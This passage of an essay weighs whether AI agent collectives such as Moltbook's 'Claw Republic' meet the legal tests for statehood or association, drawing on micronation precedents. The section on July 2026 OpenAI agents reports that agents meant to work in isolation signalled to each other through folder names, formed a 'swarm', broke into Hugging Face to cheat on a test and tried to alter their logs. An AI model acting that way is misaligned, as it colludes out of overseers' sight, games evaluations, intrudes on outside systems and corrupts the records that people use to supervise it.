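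Timing also doesn't reveal the human influence that matters most here, which is what owners write in their agents' settings. An owner can write "you believe in self-government" there and then leave the agent to post on a regular schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that files written by humans set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In a survey reported in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), 50 of 53 owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. These owners were not typical, because the survey covered only agents whose posts stood out, and fewer than a fifth of the people invited gave a usable answer.

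topherhunt thinks the sheer volume of posts rules out human steering as the main explanation, and argues that the question matters less than people suppose, because a simulated argument can still persuade. That is right about arguments. A constitution needs more than persuasive wording, though, because somebody has to obey it when they would rather not.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

A later group of agents was much better at acting together. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. One of them had an impossible task. According to *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026), the agent found that it could create folders in an internal software store and used the folder names to ask for help. Other agents found the folders and replied.

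*‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages over a week and began calling themselves the "collective" or the "swarm". Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and Policy Tensor argues that a division of labour and a hierarchy also developed. About 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Some then tried to alter their activity logs.

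This makes it hard to argue that agents start things but never finish them, as observers of Moltbook reasonably could in February. But the swarm doesn't seem to have called itself a government or asked for any legal status. Its legal position was also much simpler than the Claw Republic's, because all 1,206 agents were OpenAI's software, so Hugging Face would seek any compensation from that company.

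Smaller experiments help to distinguish agreement from government. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that chose between two meaningless options and drifted towards the same one, with no reward for agreeing. Conventions like this are easy to keep because nobody gains by breaking them. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats told a handful of agents to live as long as possible on a shared supply of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. The agents noticed one another quickly, but the result was a tragedy of the commons, in which each user draws on a shared resource without enough regard for the others. This was one small experiment, but sharing a space did not lead the agents to form a government even when a shared resource made one most useful.

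### Population, territory and control

The Montevideo Convention requires a state to have a permanent population but does not specify that it must be human. Every existing state has a human population. If a court allowed agents to count as a population, it would need to determine how many there were.

Moltbook had 2,852,409 registered agents on 3 March, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analyses a longer period and finds only about 185,000 active agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that when the site was claiming 1.5 million agents, security researchers found that roughly 17,000 humans owned them. It also reports that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Vote counts were also unreliable. An agent called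 Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, although Li counted only 55,932 agents posting or commenting in the first two weeks.

Better security could stop fake accounts but would not settle what counts as one citizen. Many agents on Moltbook described themselves as their memory files. On that view, an agent could change models and remain the same agent. If Ruth copied her agent's files to a second computer, two agents would have the same past, and the republic would have to decide whether both could vote.

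The population was not very permanent either. Of 629 agents that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study. The agents also had little of the communal life that the Cologne court looked for on Sealand. When one agent commented on another's post, the second returned the interaction about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human social networks.

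Territory is a simpler question. OpenClaw usually runs on its owner's machine, so the republic's citizens would be spread across thousands of personal computers and rented servers, while their forum runs on a company's computers. All of these machines are in existing states, whose police can seize them. If the agents moved onto servers in one building, they would be in the same position as Ruth and her 20 friends in the warehouse.

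Control over members is the hardest criterion for the republic to meet. Suppose it bans spam, and Ruth's agent keeps posting advertisements for Larder, her storage company. The republic can vote to condemn the agent but can't make it pay a fine, because the money in the agent's wallet belongs to Larder. Ruth, by contrast, can switch the agent off or edit its settings so that it votes to abolish the republic.

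Other outsiders also have power over the agent. The firm that supplies its language model could cut it off, and Moltbook could close its account. Moltbook can also influence nearly all the agents at once, because they regularly fetch and follow a file of instructions from its server, as *Form Without Function* describes. Whoever edits that file can change how the republic's citizens behave without consulting them. *Governance by Design* (2026) treats dependence on privately owned platforms as a general weakness of agent societies, which Meta's purchase exposed.

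Human governments don't have complete control over their citizens either, since people emigrate and take orders from employers. But an AI agent's operator can delete it or rewrite its political views overnight, which no employer can lawfully do to a citizen.

A collective could depend less on owners if each agent worked through a memberless company, because no human owner could then order a shutdown. But the companies would exist only under some state's law, which would weaken the collective's claim to be independent of states.

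### Whether the republic is even an association

The republic might have a better chance if it claimed only to be an unincorporated association. Agents can't be members of one, so the members would have to be the agents' owners.

Many owners probably never agreed to join a collective. Someone who told an agent to look around Moltbook and write something interesting has not consented to join a republic, even if the agent signed its constitution. Moltbook's terms make owners responsible for what their agents do there, which may help anyone harmed by an agent find someone to sue. But accepting responsibility for an agent doesn't mean agreeing to join a group with other people.

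A court could well find an association, however, if ten owners learned what their agents were doing, liked it, and started paying for the project together. Its members would be the ten owners, who could dissolve it even if every agent objected. There would be no association if only one owner took an interest, or if a single owner had registered all the agents. The July swarm would not be an association either, since OpenAI is one legal person.

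*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* observes that company law tests whether a group of humans is organized well enough to lend its autonomy to a shared project, and that the law would need equivalent criteria for AI persons. The swarm might do quite well on such a test, but no legislature has written one for agents, and a court is unlikely to create one for a group that its operator can switch off.

Moltbook also produced a rumour of a lawsuit. *Welcome to Moltbook* repeats a social media post claiming that an agent had sued a human in North Carolina for $100, alleging unpaid labour and emotional distress. A betting market still put the chance of such a suit by the end of February at only 64 percent. If somebody did file one, the court would have to determine who the claimant was before considering the claim of unpaid labour.

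### How far the micronation comparison goes

The most important legal similarity between the Claw Republic and Hutt River is that the existing state keeps its jurisdiction. Leonard Casley's notice of secession did not bind Australia, and the Claw Republic's manifesto binds nobody who hasn't agreed to it. A judge asked to enforce a contract with an agent would apply ordinary contract law, regardless of how many agents had ratified a constitution.

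But micronations consist of people. Casley owned a farm and owed tax on it, and British prosecutors could charge the Bates family with firearms offences. Their legal status exposed them to governments, but it also gave them something to bargain with and a right to be heard in court. An agent can't owe tax or be sent to prison. Its owner would face any legal claim, and many owners would presumably abandon the republic when first threatened with legal action.

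Membership counts are also less meaningful for agent collectives than for Liberland, whose online citizens each at least purported to be a different human being. An owner could increase the Claw Republic from 100 citizens to 100,000 by copying files, limited only by the budget for computing. A petition, referendum or census of agents therefore proves very little unless somebody has checked who runs the agents.

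A collective of AI agents could be harder to suppress than Rose Island, which Italy ended by destroying one platform. If the collective's members kept copies in several countries, it could survive the loss of any one server. But this would not show that it governs itself, because botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked, can also be hard to suppress, and nobody considers them self-governing.

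### Winning dealings first and status later

An advocate for agent collectives could accept all of this and answer that legal recognition tends to follow power and usefulness. The Order of Malta has no territory, yet more than a hundred governments deal with it. Legislatures created legal forms for DAOs only after people had started using DAOs to hold money.

Suppose a collective of AI agents maintains free software, holds $2 million in cryptocurrency and always pays its contractors within a day. The contractors would have little reason to ask about its legal status until a payment failed. They would then want someone to sue, and might lobby for a law that let the collective register, hold the money in its own name and be liable for its debts. Brensing argues that legal personhood exists for practical purposes like these, none of which requires consciousness. *From Slaves to Synths?* agrees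 that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but argues that none has to and that none should for now.

Legal registration seems the most plausible way for a collective to gain any kind of status, but it would make the collective something like a company. A legislature that lets the agents register is governing them. The parallel with DAOs is also limited, because DAOs had human members who could vote, lobby and hire lawyers in their own names.

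*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers how humans and artificial agents might relate if the agents came to qualify as persons in politics. They might share one constitution, or they might deal with each other as two groups under something like a "law of peoples", the philosopher John Rawls's term for principles that govern relations between separate societies. The paper leaves this question open. Agents can't come to qualify as persons just by issuing a manifesto.

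Evidence that a collective carries on after its owners stop helping could strengthen the advocate's case. Researchers could test this by asking every owner to leave their agent's settings alone for three months, replacing the language model behind a third of the agents, and checking whether the same rules still held at the end. The Moltbook shutdown was a crude version of this test, and most of the themes Li followed became much less common after it.

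The rules should also require members to give something up. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking whether a religion that banned the use of tools on the Sabbath would stop its followers from doing their owners' work that day. A republic could hold a $100 deposit for each agent, take the money when an agent broke a rule, and count how many of the punished agents stayed. If the owners replaced the lost deposits, the experiment would instead measure how long the owners were willing to keep paying.

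An investigator would check who could empty the treasury. If one owner kept a spare key, the collective's $2 million would be hard to distinguish from that owner's savings. Dealings with outsiders would be better evidence if the outsiders knew that no human stood behind the collective, had other suppliers to choose from, and renewed their contracts anyway.

Satisfied customers would not be enough to support a collective's claim to govern itself. The most persuasive sign would be a government negotiating with the collective when it could have ordered the owners to shut it down. So far, people have dealt with the owners. After the July break-in, investigators from the evaluation group METR examined the swarm's messages, apparently without needing the swarm's permission.
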